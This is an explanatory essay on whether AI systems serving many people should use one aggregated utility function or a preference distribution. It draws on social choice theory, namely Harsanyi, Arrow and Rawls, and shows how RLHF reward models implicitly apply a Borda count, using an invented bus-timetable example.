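# One utility function or a distribution of preferences for a public that disagrees

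## Utility functions, preference distributions and one worked public decision

A system that acts for many people, such as a chatbot with millions of users, software that ranks news stories, or a program that sets a town's bus times, needs some representation of what those people want. They usually disagree, and designers have two broad ways of dealing with that. They can combine everyone's values into one fixed utility function, a rule that gives preferred options higher numbers, and have the system take whichever option scores highest. Or they can have the system keep a preference distribution, which describes which preferences occur in a population and how common each one is, and decide separately how to use that description to make a choice.

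Economists, moral philosophers and voting theorists worked on most of these questions long before anyone trained a language model. Machine-learning researchers came to them because they needed a number to optimise, and they collected human judgments to get one. The vocabularies don't always match. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the main training method, Lambert (2026) points out that "value" means an estimate of future reward in one literature and a moral principle in the other, and that papers often use both senses without separating them.

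### Preferences and the numbers that stand for them

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". Calling something good, by contrast, evaluates one item on its own. Because a preference is subjective, a resident who prefers night buses is ranking them for herself, not claiming that they are better for the town or better in any impersonal sense.

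To turn a person's preferences into numbers, one normally assumes that they are complete (for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent) and transitive (if she ranks X at least as high as Y, and Y at least as high as Z, she ranks X at least as high as Z). Either assumption can fail. Completeness can fail because someone may be unable to say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Transitivity can fail in a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each one grain of sugar sweeter than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker is indifferent between them, yet she clearly prefers one end of the row to the other.

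Where both conditions hold and the list of options is finite, a utility function always exists. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, a chapter on rational choice from Cambridge University Press, explains it with a sheet of lined paper. A person writes her options on the lines, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line, then numbers the lines in any way that gives higher lines higher numbers. Those numbers are her utilities, and they represent only the positions of the options in her ranking. They do not measure pleasure or usefulness, and she does not pursue them as a further good beyond the things she ranked.

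Numbers of this kind carry only ordinal information, meaning the order of the options, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 represent the same preferences as 900, 2 and 1. Cardinal information adds the size of the gaps, which a ranking does not contain. The usual way to measure the gaps, which goes back to Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s, is to ask people about gambles. For example, a night worker might rank a timetable with night buses first, a balanced timetable second and one with only extra peak buses last. Her favourite is scored 10 and her least favourite 0. An interviewer then offers her a choice between the balanced timetable for certain and a gamble between the other two, and varies the odds until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the gamble gives her a 40% chance of the night buses, the balanced timetable scores 4.

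The 0 and the 10 were arbitrary, though, like the zero point and the size of a degree in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Her answers show the relative sizes of the gaps between her own utilities, but not whether her 10 is a larger or smaller benefit than her neighbour's 10. Adding or averaging utilities across people therefore requires a common scale from another source.

### From many people to one answer

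An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one ranking, one choice or one lottery. When nobody's preferences conflict, the rule can simply rank X above Y if anyone prefers X to Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several common ways to handle conflicts. Decision-makers can convert everything to a single unit and add it up, as cost-benefit analysis does with money, or count how many people prefer each option. They can treat every conflict as a tie, but then one mild objection can cancel a large gain to everybody else. They can also weigh the considerations by intuition, or get the parties to talk until their preferences move closer together. An automated system can do the adding and counting directly, which is one reason those two methods get most of the attention.

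How much the rule matters depends on the kind of decision. In an individual decision, the outcome can differ from person to person. A music service can play jazz for one listener and metal for another without the two having to agree. In a shared decision, everyone gets the same outcome, as with the destination of a family holiday or the timetable of a bus route. If the music service knew each listener's preferences perfectly, it would have almost everything it needed, but a bus planner with the same knowledge would still have to choose between conflicting preferences. Some decisions are partly shared. A chatbot could in principle answer each user differently, but developers who train it on one score for everybody make part of its behaviour a shared decision, perhaps without intending to.

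### How RLHF turns comparisons into a reward model and a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known method for learning such a score from people instead of writing it by hand. In the standard recipe, as Lambert describes it, developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then show annotators pairs of answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and use the replies to train a reward model, a second network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the chance that an annotator prefers the first is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators'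 actual choices as probable as possible. In the last step, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and further training makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. The result is a policy, a rule for choosing that assigns a probability to each possible answer.

The reward model doesn't receive the annotators' identities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's judgment but never reaches the model, and the person's identity is the plainest case. The model still has to give each answer a single number, so it aggregates the annotators' preferences whether or not anyone chose a rule for doing so. The rule it uses in effect is the Borda count, an old voting method.

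Most of the information about how strongly people prefer an answer is lost too. Lambert describes an early data collection at the AI company Anthropic in which annotators marked on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was. The developers then reduced those marks to better or worse for training. Meta included the size of the preference in the training formula for Llama 2, but removed it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements. So the input is close to ordinal even though the output looks cardinal. A wide gap between two scores reflects how lopsided the judgments were and does not, in general, measure how much people cared.

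### Three things called a distribution

A preference distribution, in the strict sense, records how preferences vary between people. For example, commuters want buses at eight in the morning and night workers want them at two, and further questioning will not remove that difference.

A single person's preferences also vary. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* observes that whether somebody prefers coffee or beer depends on the hour, the weather and what she is eating. Siththaranjan and colleagues add the day of the week and the month of the year. They also count random noise as a source of variation, modelling each judgment as the person's underlying utility for an option plus a random error. Annotators can also shift as they label many examples in a row, which Lambert notes is a problem for methods that treat the labels as independent.

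A learner can also be uncertain about the public's preferences because its data are limited. Suppose that 60% of a large city wants more night buses. A random poll of 100 residents would typically miss that share by about five percentage points, and a poll of 10,000 by about half a point. A statistician would also use a distribution to describe her uncertainty about the share, but it would narrow towards a single value as more answers came in, while the city stayed split 60 to 40. Siththaranjan and colleagues make the same distinction about their method, which estimates a spread of utilities for each option, whereas an ordinary reward model estimates one number. The spread is meant to capture hidden context, and it need not shrink to a point even with infinite data.

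Mixing these up leads to the wrong remedy. A developer who mistakes disagreement for ignorance will keep collecting data and wait for a consensus that never comes. One who mistakes ignorance for disagreement may build elaborate protections for a minority that a larger sample would show not to exist. Disagreement between people and wavering within them can also look identical in anonymous data. If 60 of 100 replies favour option X, perhaps 60 people firmly want X and 40 firmly oppose it, which is a political conflict. Or perhaps all 100 are nearly indifferent and each picks X six times out of ten, which is hardly a problem. Telling these cases apart requires asking the same people more than once and tracking each person's answers.

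A preference distribution is also not a lottery. If a quarter of a town wants night buses, no one is obliged to run them in a quarter of the months, although a designer could choose to.

### What "static" adds to "single"

A utility function is single if it represents everybody, and static if it stays the same when the people it represents change. A model of preferences can have either property without the other. A town that surveys its residents every month and fits one new function to each survey has a single function that is not static. If the town instead surveys everybody once, records the full distribution of preferences and never asks again, it has a static preference distribution. That distribution will become inaccurate as people move in and out, even if nobody who stays changes their mind.

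The standard economic model of a person is static. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* lists among its assumptions that preferences are stable and settled before the person chooses, and that they do not depend on context or how the choice is framed. The chapter calls the second assumption "scarcely tenable even as an extreme idealization". Reinforcement learning started from a similar assumption, that the same action in the same situation always earns the same numerical reward, but Lambert stresses that human preferences drift.

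A utility function can stay fixed across contexts if we describe the options more fully. "Coffee or beer" has no stable answer, but "coffee with cereal at seven in the morning" and "beer on a hot afternoon after mowing the lawn" can each have a fixed place in a ranking. However, if somebody prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, a defender of the fixed function can always claim that X when the alternative is Y is a different option from X when the alternative is Z. No pattern of choices would then count as inconsistent, so the defender needs a principle for deciding which differences between options are real.

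Describing outcomes more fully also doesn't help when a person comes to want something else. Philosophers distinguish changes of preference that come through beliefs from changes in what a person values. A resident who learns that the night bus always runs late may rank it lower while still wanting a quick ride home. A fixed function over outcomes, combined with the new information, can account for her new ranking. If she comes to care more about quiet streets than about quick rides, the function itself is out of date. Some authors hold that such changes in values are only apparent and that stable preferences lie underneath. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several arguments against this view, including the success of explanations that attribute changes in behaviour to changes in preference, for instance through habit, imitation or parental influence.

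### One timetable for a hundred residents

This example and its numbers are invented. Each month, a scheduling system chooses one bus timetable for a town of 100 residents. Timetable A runs more buses at peak hours, B balances service across the whole day, and C includes night buses. The residents fall into three groups, and everyone within a group has the same utilities, measured on a common scale from 0 to 10.

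| | Residents | A: more peak buses | B: balanced | C: night buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 55 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Daytime users | 20 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Night workers | 25 | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| **Average utility** | 100 | 4.30 | 4.95 | 5.30 |
| **Lowest utility** | | 0 | 4 | 3 |

The example deliberately omits most of the difficulties above. The system knows every number exactly and no resident wavers, so the only variation left is between people. The example also assumes the common scale, so a 6 for a commuter is the same amount of benefit as a 6 for a night worker. Neither votes nor gambles could have established that.

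One natural rule, that of classical utilitarianism, is to pick the timetable with the highest average utility. For A the average is (55 × 6 + 20 × 5 + 25 × 0) / 100, or 4.30. The same calculation gives 4.95 for B and 5.30 for C, so the system runs the night buses. Nearly half of C's average comes from the night workers, who are a quarter of the town and have far more at stake than anybody else. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports something close to this rule.

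Another rule is to choose the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. The 55 commuters prefer A to B and the other 45 residents prefer B, so A beats B. A also beats C by 75 to 25, because the daytime users join the commuters. The system therefore runs the extra peak buses. This rule uses only each resident's ranking, so the result would be the same if the night workers rated A at 3.9 instead of 0.

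Maximin, the rule that picks the option whose worst-off person or group does best, gives yet another answer. The night workers get 0 under A and the daytime users get 3 under C, but nobody gets less than 4 under B, so the system runs the balanced timetable. Maximin requires comparing utility levels across groups, but the number of people in each group doesn't affect the result, so one night worker would count as much as twenty-five.

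Each of these rules has serious defenders, and a town council could reasonably adopt any of them. Applied to the same residents, they select C, A and B respectively. The residents answered honestly, the count is correct, and the system already has every preference in town, so another survey would not change the results. Someone has to decide how to turn those preferences into a choice before the system can produce a timetable.

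## Deciding whether one utility function can stand for everyone

A town council that wants to use a single utility function to set its timetable can appeal to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It shows that if individuals and society both handle risk consistently, and society never overrides a preference that everybody shares, then society must rank its options by a weighted sum of individual utilities. Economists routinely make assumptions like these, so the theorem is probably the strongest argument for combining a population's values into a single function. But it doesn't establish everything a council would need, and Harsanyi's critics have mostly focused on what is missing.

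### Harsanyi's theorem

In this theory, a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as a 30% chance of timetable A and a 70% chance of timetable C. Its expected utility is the average of the outcomes' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. Most policies are lotteries, since nobody knows exactly how they will turn out.

A person satisfies the expected-utility axioms if she ranks lotteries consistently enough that ranking them by the expected value of some utility function gives the same order. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955) uses a version of the axioms by the economist Jacob Marschak. In this version, a person must be able to rank all lotteries in a single order. If she ranks P above Q and Q above R, she must be indifferent between Q and some mixture of P and R. There must also be at least four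 lotteries such that she is not indifferent between any two of them. The most important axiom is substitution, which says that if she is indifferent between Q and Q′, she must also be indifferent between a larger lottery that contains Q and the same lottery with Q′ in its place.

Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out the premises of the theorem as follows:

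- Each individual's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected-utility axioms.
- The preferences of the social observer, meaning whoever ranks the options on society's behalf, satisfy them too.
- The observer follows unanimous preferences. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the observer. If at least one person prefers X to Y and nobody prefers Y to X, the observer prefers X. Economists call this the Pareto principle.

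It follows that the observer's utility for any lottery p has the form

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + a₂U₂(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

where U₁ to Uₙ are the individuals' expected utilities, a₁ to aₙ are positive weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

To see why, suppose two lotteries give every resident the same expected utility. Everyone is indifferent between them, so the observer must be too. The observer's score can therefore depend only on the list of residents' expected utilities. If a fair coin decides between lotteries p and q, each resident's expected utility is halfway between her expected utilities for p and q. The observer satisfies the same axioms, so the social score is also halfway between its values for p and q. The same averaging applies to a 30–70 draw or any other mixture, in proportion to its probabilities. A formula that squared the utilities before adding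 them would break this rule, and only weighted sums plus a constant always satisfy it. If one resident gains and nobody loses, the score must go up, so the weights can all be positive.

With equal weights for all hundred residents, W ranks the timetables by average utility, so C wins and the system runs the night buses.

The premises also exclude some rival rules, such as ranking lotteries by the lowest expected utility of any group. Under that rule, the council would prefer a coin toss between A and C to either timetable. The toss gives commuters 5, daytime users 4 and night workers 5, so its lowest figure is 4, compared with 0 for A and 3 for C. Expected utility doesn't allow this preference, because the score of a toss always lies between the scores of its outcomes.

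### The practical case for one function

Hibbard gave a more practical argument in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014). He pointed out that incomplete or intransitive preferences don't support the choice of a most preferred outcome, and that a utility function avoids both defects. He also observed that people tend to think of ethics as a set of rules, and rules can conflict. "Please the majority" and "leave no group with nothing" are both sensible for a timetable, but the first favours A and the second excludes it. A utility function fixes in advance how much of one aim the town will give up for the other.

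Consistency has some value in itself. A system that ranked timetable A above B, B above C and C above A would always rank another timetable above the current one, and the town would pay for new signs with each change. A fixed function also treats like cases alike, so two districts with the same residents and roads get the same service. The council can also publish the function, so that any resident with the table of utilities and the weights can recompute the 5.30, or object that the night workers' figures came from a bad survey.

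These are real advantages, but they don't show that the function is the right one. A function that gave night workers almost no weight would be just as consistent and easy to audit. A council could also publish a voting procedure or the rules of a lottery for residents to check. And a reward model, which is a large neural network, is much harder to audit than a table of nine numbers.

### Where the weights come from

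Harsanyi's premises don't determine the weights, and in the town the selected option depends on them. If each commuter and each daytime user has a weight of 1, the weighted sum selects A when a night worker's weight is below 0.35, B when it is between 0.35 and about 0.77, and C when it is higher. The weighted sums in all three ranges satisfy every premise of the theorem.

Giving everyone the same weight, the natural suggestion, means nothing without a common scale, which gambles cannot supply. Suppose the council had only the gambles to go on and, trying to be even-handed, scored each resident's worst timetable 0 and her best 1.

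| | Residents | A: more peak buses | B: balanced | C: night buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuters | 55 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Daytime users | 20 | 0.667 | 1 | 0 |
| Night workers | 25 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 |
| **Average** | 100 | 0.683 | 0.575 | 0.25 |

The winner changes from C to A, although no resident has changed her mind. On the original scale, a commuter's best and worst timetables were 2 points apart and a night worker's were 10 points apart. The new scale makes both gaps equal to 1, which has the same effect as counting a night worker's original points one-fifth as much as a commuter's.

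Economists call this method relative utilitarianism, and Mongin and Pivato list several who have derived it, or something close to it, from axioms. One attraction is that nobody gets extra influence by claiming to have more at stake. But adding an option that comes last can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone proposes timetable D, which has no peak buses and is worth 0 to a commuter, 5 to a daytime user and 5 to a night worker on the original scale. D comes last on either method, but it becomes the new bottom of a commuter's scale, which shrinks the gap between A and B for her from 0.5 to 0.17. The averages become 0.683 for A, 0.758 for B and 0.617 for C, so B now wins.

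Harsanyi thought that people could compare utilities directly, using ordinary evidence. In the notes to his 1955 paper, he argued that if two people are alike in every observable way, assuming that one has a greater capacity for satisfaction goes against normal inductive reasoning. If they differ in some respect, such as sex, but nothing indicates that this affects satisfaction, assuming a difference in their capacity for satisfaction is still unwarranted, though he admitted that the inference is weaker. He expected that better statistics could narrow the margins of error. He also conceded that where comparisons lack an objective basis, the observer's own values can affect the weights.

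He had a separate argument for equal weights. He proposed that an impartial judge ranks social outcomes as if she had an equal chance of being put in anybody's place, with that person's circumstances and tastes. In the town, she would have a 55% chance of being a commuter, 20% of being a daytime user and 25% of being a night worker. Her expected utilities would be the averages in the original table, so she would choose C.

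Mongin and Pivato collect several problems with this judge. Alice may be able to adopt some of Cleopatra's or Shakespeare's preferences, but presumably not all of them. If she sets aside all her own preferences, it also becomes unclear who is judging. Prasanta Pattanaik objected in 1968 that judges would bring their own attitudes to risk and so arrive at different functions. The scale problem also returns, because multiplying one person's utilities by ten and dividing her weight by ten leaves the sum unchanged. Mongin and Pivato think Harsanyi was closer to the truth earlier, when he allowed that each observer arrives at a personal set of weights. If so, a council that picks weights is making its own ethical judgment rather than deriving them from the theorem.

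### Whether the numbers measure welfare

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark doubted that numbers drawn from gambles measure how well people's lives go, and that problem remains even after the weights are settled. The night worker in the earlier interview scored the balanced timetable at 4 because she was indifferent between it and a 40% chance of night buses. A more cautious colleague, who benefits from each timetable exactly as much as she does, might demand a 70% chance before giving up the balanced timetable, which would put its score at 7. If all 25 night workers were like him, the average for B would rise from 4.95 to 5.70 and B would beat C, only because the night workers were more cautious about risk.

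Mongin and Pivato point out that if U represents someone's preferences over lotteries, then so does any increasing transformation of U, such as its exponential, because it puts the lotteries in the same order. The only special thing about U is that one can calculate its value for a lottery by averaging its values for the outcomes, and nothing in the axioms connects that convenience with welfare. In Sen and Weymark's view, Harsanyi proved a result about sums of these utility numbers, whereas utilitarianism is about sums of well-being.

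Harsanyi was never persuaded by this objection. He replied to Sen that if policy is going to add these numbers up, refusing to call them welfare is a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends him with an analogy. Calling one cube "twice as big" as another could mean that its sides are twice as long, that its faces have twice the area, or that it has twice the volume. Ordinary talk about size does not settle which, so somebody has to choose. She argues, tentatively, that "well-being" was unsettled in the same way before decision theory. People could say which lives were better, and that a hundred dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, but no single measure of the gaps was the correct one. Harsanyi picked a measure that fits what people already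 said and has the added merit of coming from judgments about which differences are worth taking risks for. Greaves calls the question of whether he picked the "real" one "a semantic storm in a teacup". She accepts that his argument gets only as far as weighted utilitarianism, with the weights still open.

Her defence helps a town council less than it helps Harsanyi. If no fact settles which measure is right, then the cautious and the bold night workers move the timetable in different directions because somebody chose to measure by gambles, and the council owes them a reason for that choice. Mongin and Pivato take a more balanced view than either side. Critics have shown only that the numbers might not measure welfare, not that they don't. Several sets of extra axioms would justify treating the numbers as measures of welfare, but each set needs its own argument.

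### Diamond's coin toss

The theorem also requires society itself to satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Diamond (1967) questioned that requirement in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a short comment on Harsanyi's paper. Suppose Ann and Ben need the same indivisible good equally, and whoever gets it has utility 1 while the other has 0. The council can give it to Ann or toss a fair coin. The total is 1 in every case, so a council that ranks the options by an equally weighted sum is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives Ben a "fair shake". But if the council is indifferent between giving the good to Ann and giving it to Ben, preferring the toss to both violates the substitution axiom.

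Economists can judge such cases ex ante, by people's prospects before the uncertainty resolves, or ex post, by what people have afterwards. Ex ante, the toss gives Ann and Ben 0.5 each. Ex post, one of them has 1 and the other has nothing, as if there had been no toss.

The two views can conflict. In an example that Mongin and Pivato take from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico, one policy gives one person 3 and another person 1 for certain. Under a second policy, a coin toss decides which of them gets 4 and which gets 0. The second policy is more equal ex ante, since both people expect 2, but less equal ex post, since there is certain to be a gap of 4. Someone who wants an egalitarian policy has to decide which kind of equality she means. The town has a milder version of this problem. A monthly toss between A and C gives the three groups expected utilities of 5, 4 and 5, which looks fairly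 even, but in any given month either the night workers have 0 or the daytime users have 3.

Harsanyi replied that society should meet the same standards of rationality as an individual. Sen answered that this begs the question, since we use examples like Diamond's to find out what those standards are. Harsanyi's more interesting reply was that a "great lottery of life" had already determined who Ann and Ben would be, so each had already had an equal chance at the good and a further toss would add nothing. Mongin and Pivato think this can be countered. Simon Grant and colleagues have argued that lotteries over who one is and lotteries over what happens need not obey the same axioms. Ben could also object that the lottery of life never took place.

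Mark Machina, another economist, defended the preference for tossing with a story about a mother who has one present and two children. She could give it to either child but would rather let chance decide. The usual objection is that she will contradict herself. Once the coin has chosen her daughter, she again faces the choice between giving the present outright and tossing, so it seems that she should toss again, and then again. Machina answered that the objection assumes that risks people have already run are irrelevant to what should happen next. That is a version of separability, the principle that what might have happened on one branch of a lottery doesn't affect the value of another. People who reject expected utility reject that principle. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences (1990)*, a technical paper on such preferences, calls his argument quite compelling. *Instrumental Rationality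 Without Separability (2018)* argues that a person may care about a prospect in its own right and not only for the outcomes it leads to, in which case her later choices don't show that she was irrational.

A single utility function can still accommodate Diamond's objection if it treats losing a fair coin toss and being passed over without one as different outcomes with different utilities. Its designers then have to assign a utility to having had a chance, and the function no longer depends only on who gets what.

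The unanimity premise also has an ex ante problem, because people can agree for incompatible reasons. In another of Mongin and Pivato's examples, two people consider a policy under which one of them will gain 20 and the other will lose 10. Which one gains depends on how the world turns out. Each thinks there is a 60% chance that she will gain, so each expects 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 10 = 8 and supports the policy. They are unanimous only because they disagree about both the facts and what they want. Mongin proved in 1995 that when two people differ in both their utilities and their probabilities, the premises of Harsanyi's theorem generally contradict each other. A council could avoid this by taking the probabilities from the best evidence and only the utilities from residents. That would respect unanimity about final outcomes, but an outcome that looks final in one description is often a further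 gamble in a more detailed one.

### The separateness of persons

John Rawls objected to adding up different people's utilities at all. A patient can sensibly accept an unpleasant hour at the dentist to avoid months of toothache, because she is the one who benefits. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls argued that utilitarians ignore the separateness of persons when they extend this reasoning to a whole society, as though one person's gain made up for another's loss.

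With 55 commuters, the sum favours the night workers. If the number of commuters rises to 130 and the other groups stay the same, the totals become 880 for A, 870 for B and 830 for C, so the system runs A. Compared with B, each commuter gains one point and each night worker falls from 4 to 0. No individual gains nearly as much as each night worker loses, but A has the highest total because there are so many commuters.

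A utilitarian can answer that ignoring the commuters' numbers also fails to take them seriously as separate persons. Under maximin, the balanced timetable would win even if the town had a million commuters and one night worker. Rawls and Harsanyi both asked what people would choose if they did not know who they would be. Harsanyi gave each position an equal probability and arrived at average utility, while Rawls rejected those probabilities and arrived at maximin, so they would choose different timetables for the town.

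A planner can also choose a rule between the plain sum and maximin, such as adding the square roots of people's utilities, so that an extra point counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Both this rule and maximin are still single functions, so Rawls's argument counts against the plain sum but not, by itself, against using a single function.

The alternatives, though, can lead a planner to choose an option that everyone affected likes less. Mongin and Pivato describe two lotteries in which a coin decides which of two people gets the larger amount. The first lottery pays 81 to one person and 9 to the other, and the second pays 64 and 25. Both people expect 45 from the first and 44.5 from the second, so both prefer the first. A planner who adds the square roots of the final amounts gets 9 + 3 = 12 for the first lottery and 8 + 5 = 13 for the second, and so picks the second.

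### Values with no common measure

Value pluralists doubt that every consideration can go on one scale. Suppose a new route would cut ten minutes from the journey to the hospital but run past a cemetery where families want quiet. A resident might think that building the route is neither better nor worse than leaving the cemetery quiet. If she thought the two options exactly equal, saving eleven minutes instead of ten should make her prefer the route. Often such a small improvement doesn't decide the matter, and the philosopher Joseph Raz took this as the mark of incommensurable values, which have no common measure.

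Such a resident lacks complete preferences, so the theorem doesn't apply to her. The obvious reply is Hibbard's point about practical choice, that the bus will go one way or the other and a system with no complete ranking has no best option to select. But having to choose doesn't prove that the options were comparable. A council may pick the cemetery route this year without accepting any general exchange rate between quiet and minutes.

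Economists have found ways to keep part of the theorem. Mongin and Pivato cite work by Eric Danan, Thibault Gajdos and Jean-Marc Tallon, who represent each person and the observer by a set of utility functions instead of one. A similar idea helps when a council can't agree on exact weights. Suppose its members agree only that a night worker's weight should be between 0.5 and 1. B ranks above A at every weight in that range, so the council can drop A. B ranks above C at some of those weights and below it at others, so the range doesn't determine which of the two to choose.

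### What Arrow's theorem does and does not exclude

People sometimes cite Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem as proof that no function can represent a whole society. Arrow considered rules that turn everyone's rankings of three or more options into one social ranking. The rule must work for any combination of individual rankings and produce a complete and transitive social ranking. If everyone prefers X to Y, the social ranking must put X above Y. The social ranking of X and Y must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. There can be no dictator, a person whose strict preferences always become society's. Arrow proved that no rule meets all of these conditions.

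Majority voting shows the difficulty, because majority preferences can form a circle. Suppose a third of a town ranks the timetables A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the last third C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Voting methods that award points for each position on a ballot avoid the circle, but they violate independence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*, some critics deny that a reasonable procedure must satisfy all the conditions.

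Averaging utilities escapes Arrow's theorem because the theorem covers only rules that take rankings as input. With the residents' utilities on a common scale, the average gives a complete and transitive ranking, follows unanimous preferences and has no dictator. It also compares A with C using only the utilities of A and C, so adding the hopeless timetable D does not change the original averages of 4.30, 4.95 and 5.30. Sen showed in 1970 that knowing the gaps between each person's utilities does not avoid the impossibility unless those gaps can also be compared across people. Escaping Arrow's theorem this way therefore depends on interpersonal comparison, which was also a problem for Harsanyi's argument.

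### Making the person an input

A defender of one function might say that it can take the person as an input as well as the option, so it doesn't have to treat everybody the same. It then returns 10 for night buses when the person is a night worker and 4 when the person is a commuter. The idea goes back at least to Sen, who in 1970 considered preferences over pairs of a social outcome and a person. In machine learning, *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) writes a user's utility as u(x; β), where x is a language model's answer and β describes the user.

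This works for individual decisions, such as what a music service plays to each listener, but it doesn't settle shared ones. For the town, the function returns the same nine utilities as the original table, and the council still has to choose one timetable for three groups.

Aouad and colleagues complete the missing step by averaging u(x; β) over the population. They justify this target with Harsanyi's theorem and show that the usual way of fitting one function to pooled comparisons can miss it. But the theorem only supports a weighted sum. The equal weights and common scale come from their model's technical assumptions that every user has utility 0 for one reference option and that random noise of the same size affects every user's choices. The noise in effect sets the unit of utility, so a user who very consistently chooses one answer over another is treated as having a large utility difference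 between them. This convention may be sensible, but it still compares utility between people, and it gives more weight to someone whose preferences are mild but very steady.

### When one function is defensible

The case for one function is strongest where people already accept a common unit. A hospital with many patients and only a few doses of a drug might maximise the expected number of recoveries, on the view that one person's recovery counts as much as another's. It doesn't have to compare how recovery feels to different patients. But Diamond's coin objection still applies when two patients have the same chance of recovery and there is only one dose, because the expected number of recoveries is the same whether the hospital flips a coin or simply picks one of them.

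Where no such unit exists, a single function is defensible for a shared decision if the following conditions hold, at least roughly:

- Someone accountable has chosen the common scale and the weights, and has published them with reasons.
- The people affected agree about the relevant facts, or the function takes its probabilities from evidence and only its utilities from them.
- People care mainly about what they end up with, or the function also counts the chances they were given.
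- The function protects anyone who stands to lose a great deal, or its designers can justify that person's loss to her.
- The values at stake can be traded off at rates that the people affected could accept.

For an individual decision, the function should take the person as an input, and most of the weighing between people then drops out.

Few public decisions will meet all of these conditions, but some failures don't matter in practice. A council can vary the scale and the weights across the range its residents would seriously propose and see whether the choice changes. If the same timetable keeps winning, the disagreement about weights doesn't affect the decision, and one function is enough. In this town the choice does change. A council that runs the night buses based on a weighted sum should at least publish that B would have won if a night worker had counted for between 0.35 and about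 0.77 of a commuter, and that A would have won if a night worker had counted for less than 0.35.

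## What a single function learned from pooled judgments does to disagreement

A council that adds up weighted utilities has to choose the weights, and residents can argue with its choice. Developers who train a reward model on pooled judgments usually combine them by roughly the Borda count without having chosen that rule, so the people who gave the judgments have no such decision to argue with.

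### How fitting scores becomes a voting rule

Suppose the town's scheduling system has to learn from comparisons, without access to the table of utilities. Staff show residents two timetables at a time, ask about each pair equally often, and record the answers without names. If residents answer without error, 55% of the answers favour A over B, 75% favour A over C, and 75% favour B over C.

An option's Borda score is the share of comparisons with other options that it wins, averaged over the population. A wins 55% of its comparisons with B and 75% of those with C, so its Borda score is 0.65. B's is 0.60 and C's is 0.25.

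Write r(x) for timetable x's score and s(t) for 1 / (1 + e^−t), so that the Bradley–Terry chance of a resident preferring x to y is s(r(x) − r(y)). If p(x, y) is the share of answers that favour x over y, then training maximises the average log-probability of the answers, which for that pair is

p(x, y) · ln s(r(x) − r(y)) + (1 − p(x, y)) · ln s(r(y) − r(x))

When r(x) rises slightly, this expression changes at the rate p(x, y) − s(r(x) − r(y)), which is the share of comparisons that x actually won minus the share that the model predicts. At the best fit, no small change in r(x) can improve the total, so these differences must add up to zero across all of x's opponents:

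sum over y of s(r(x) − r(y)) = sum over y of p(x, y)

In other words, each option's predicted wins equal its actual wins. The right-hand side is x's Borda score multiplied by the number of opponents. Adding ½ to both sides, as if x had also tied a contest with itself, makes the left-hand side the sum of s(r(x) − r(z)) over every option z, including x. This sum is the same increasing function of r(x) for every option, so the option with the higher Borda score always has the higher fitted score.

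For the timetables, the fitted scores are about 1.17 for A and 1.03 for B, with C's score arbitrarily set to 0. The model predicts that 54% prefer A to B, 76% prefer A to C and 74% prefer B to C. Each prediction is about one percentage point off because two gaps between scores can't reproduce three independent percentages. However, each timetable's total predicted wins match its actual total. For A, the predicted 0.54 + 0.76 equals the actual 0.55 + 0.75.

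*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and notes that Bradley and Terry independently rediscovered it. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to RLHF and showed that it holds whatever the hidden context is, such as the annotator's identity or the instructions she received.

The result assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each option. If staff ask about some timetables more often than others, the scores follow a weighted Borda count, in which wins against those timetables count for more. Many developers replace the split on each pair with the majority's answer before training, treating the minority's answers as noise. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into a different voting rule, Copeland's, which counts how many opponents an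 option beats by majority. A then beats two opponents, B beats one and C beats none, and the training data no longer include the 25%'s preference for night buses.

A Borda count doesn't always favour the majority. Suppose the daytime users liked A least and ranked the timetables B, C, A. A would still beat both B and C with the commuters' 55%. But B would beat C by 75 to 25, which would give B a Borda score of 0.60, against 0.55 for A and 0.35 for C. The fitted function would therefore put B, the balanced timetable, first, even though a majority prefers A. Borda tends to reward broadly acceptable options. Some people see this as a strength, but critics complain that it produces bland winners.

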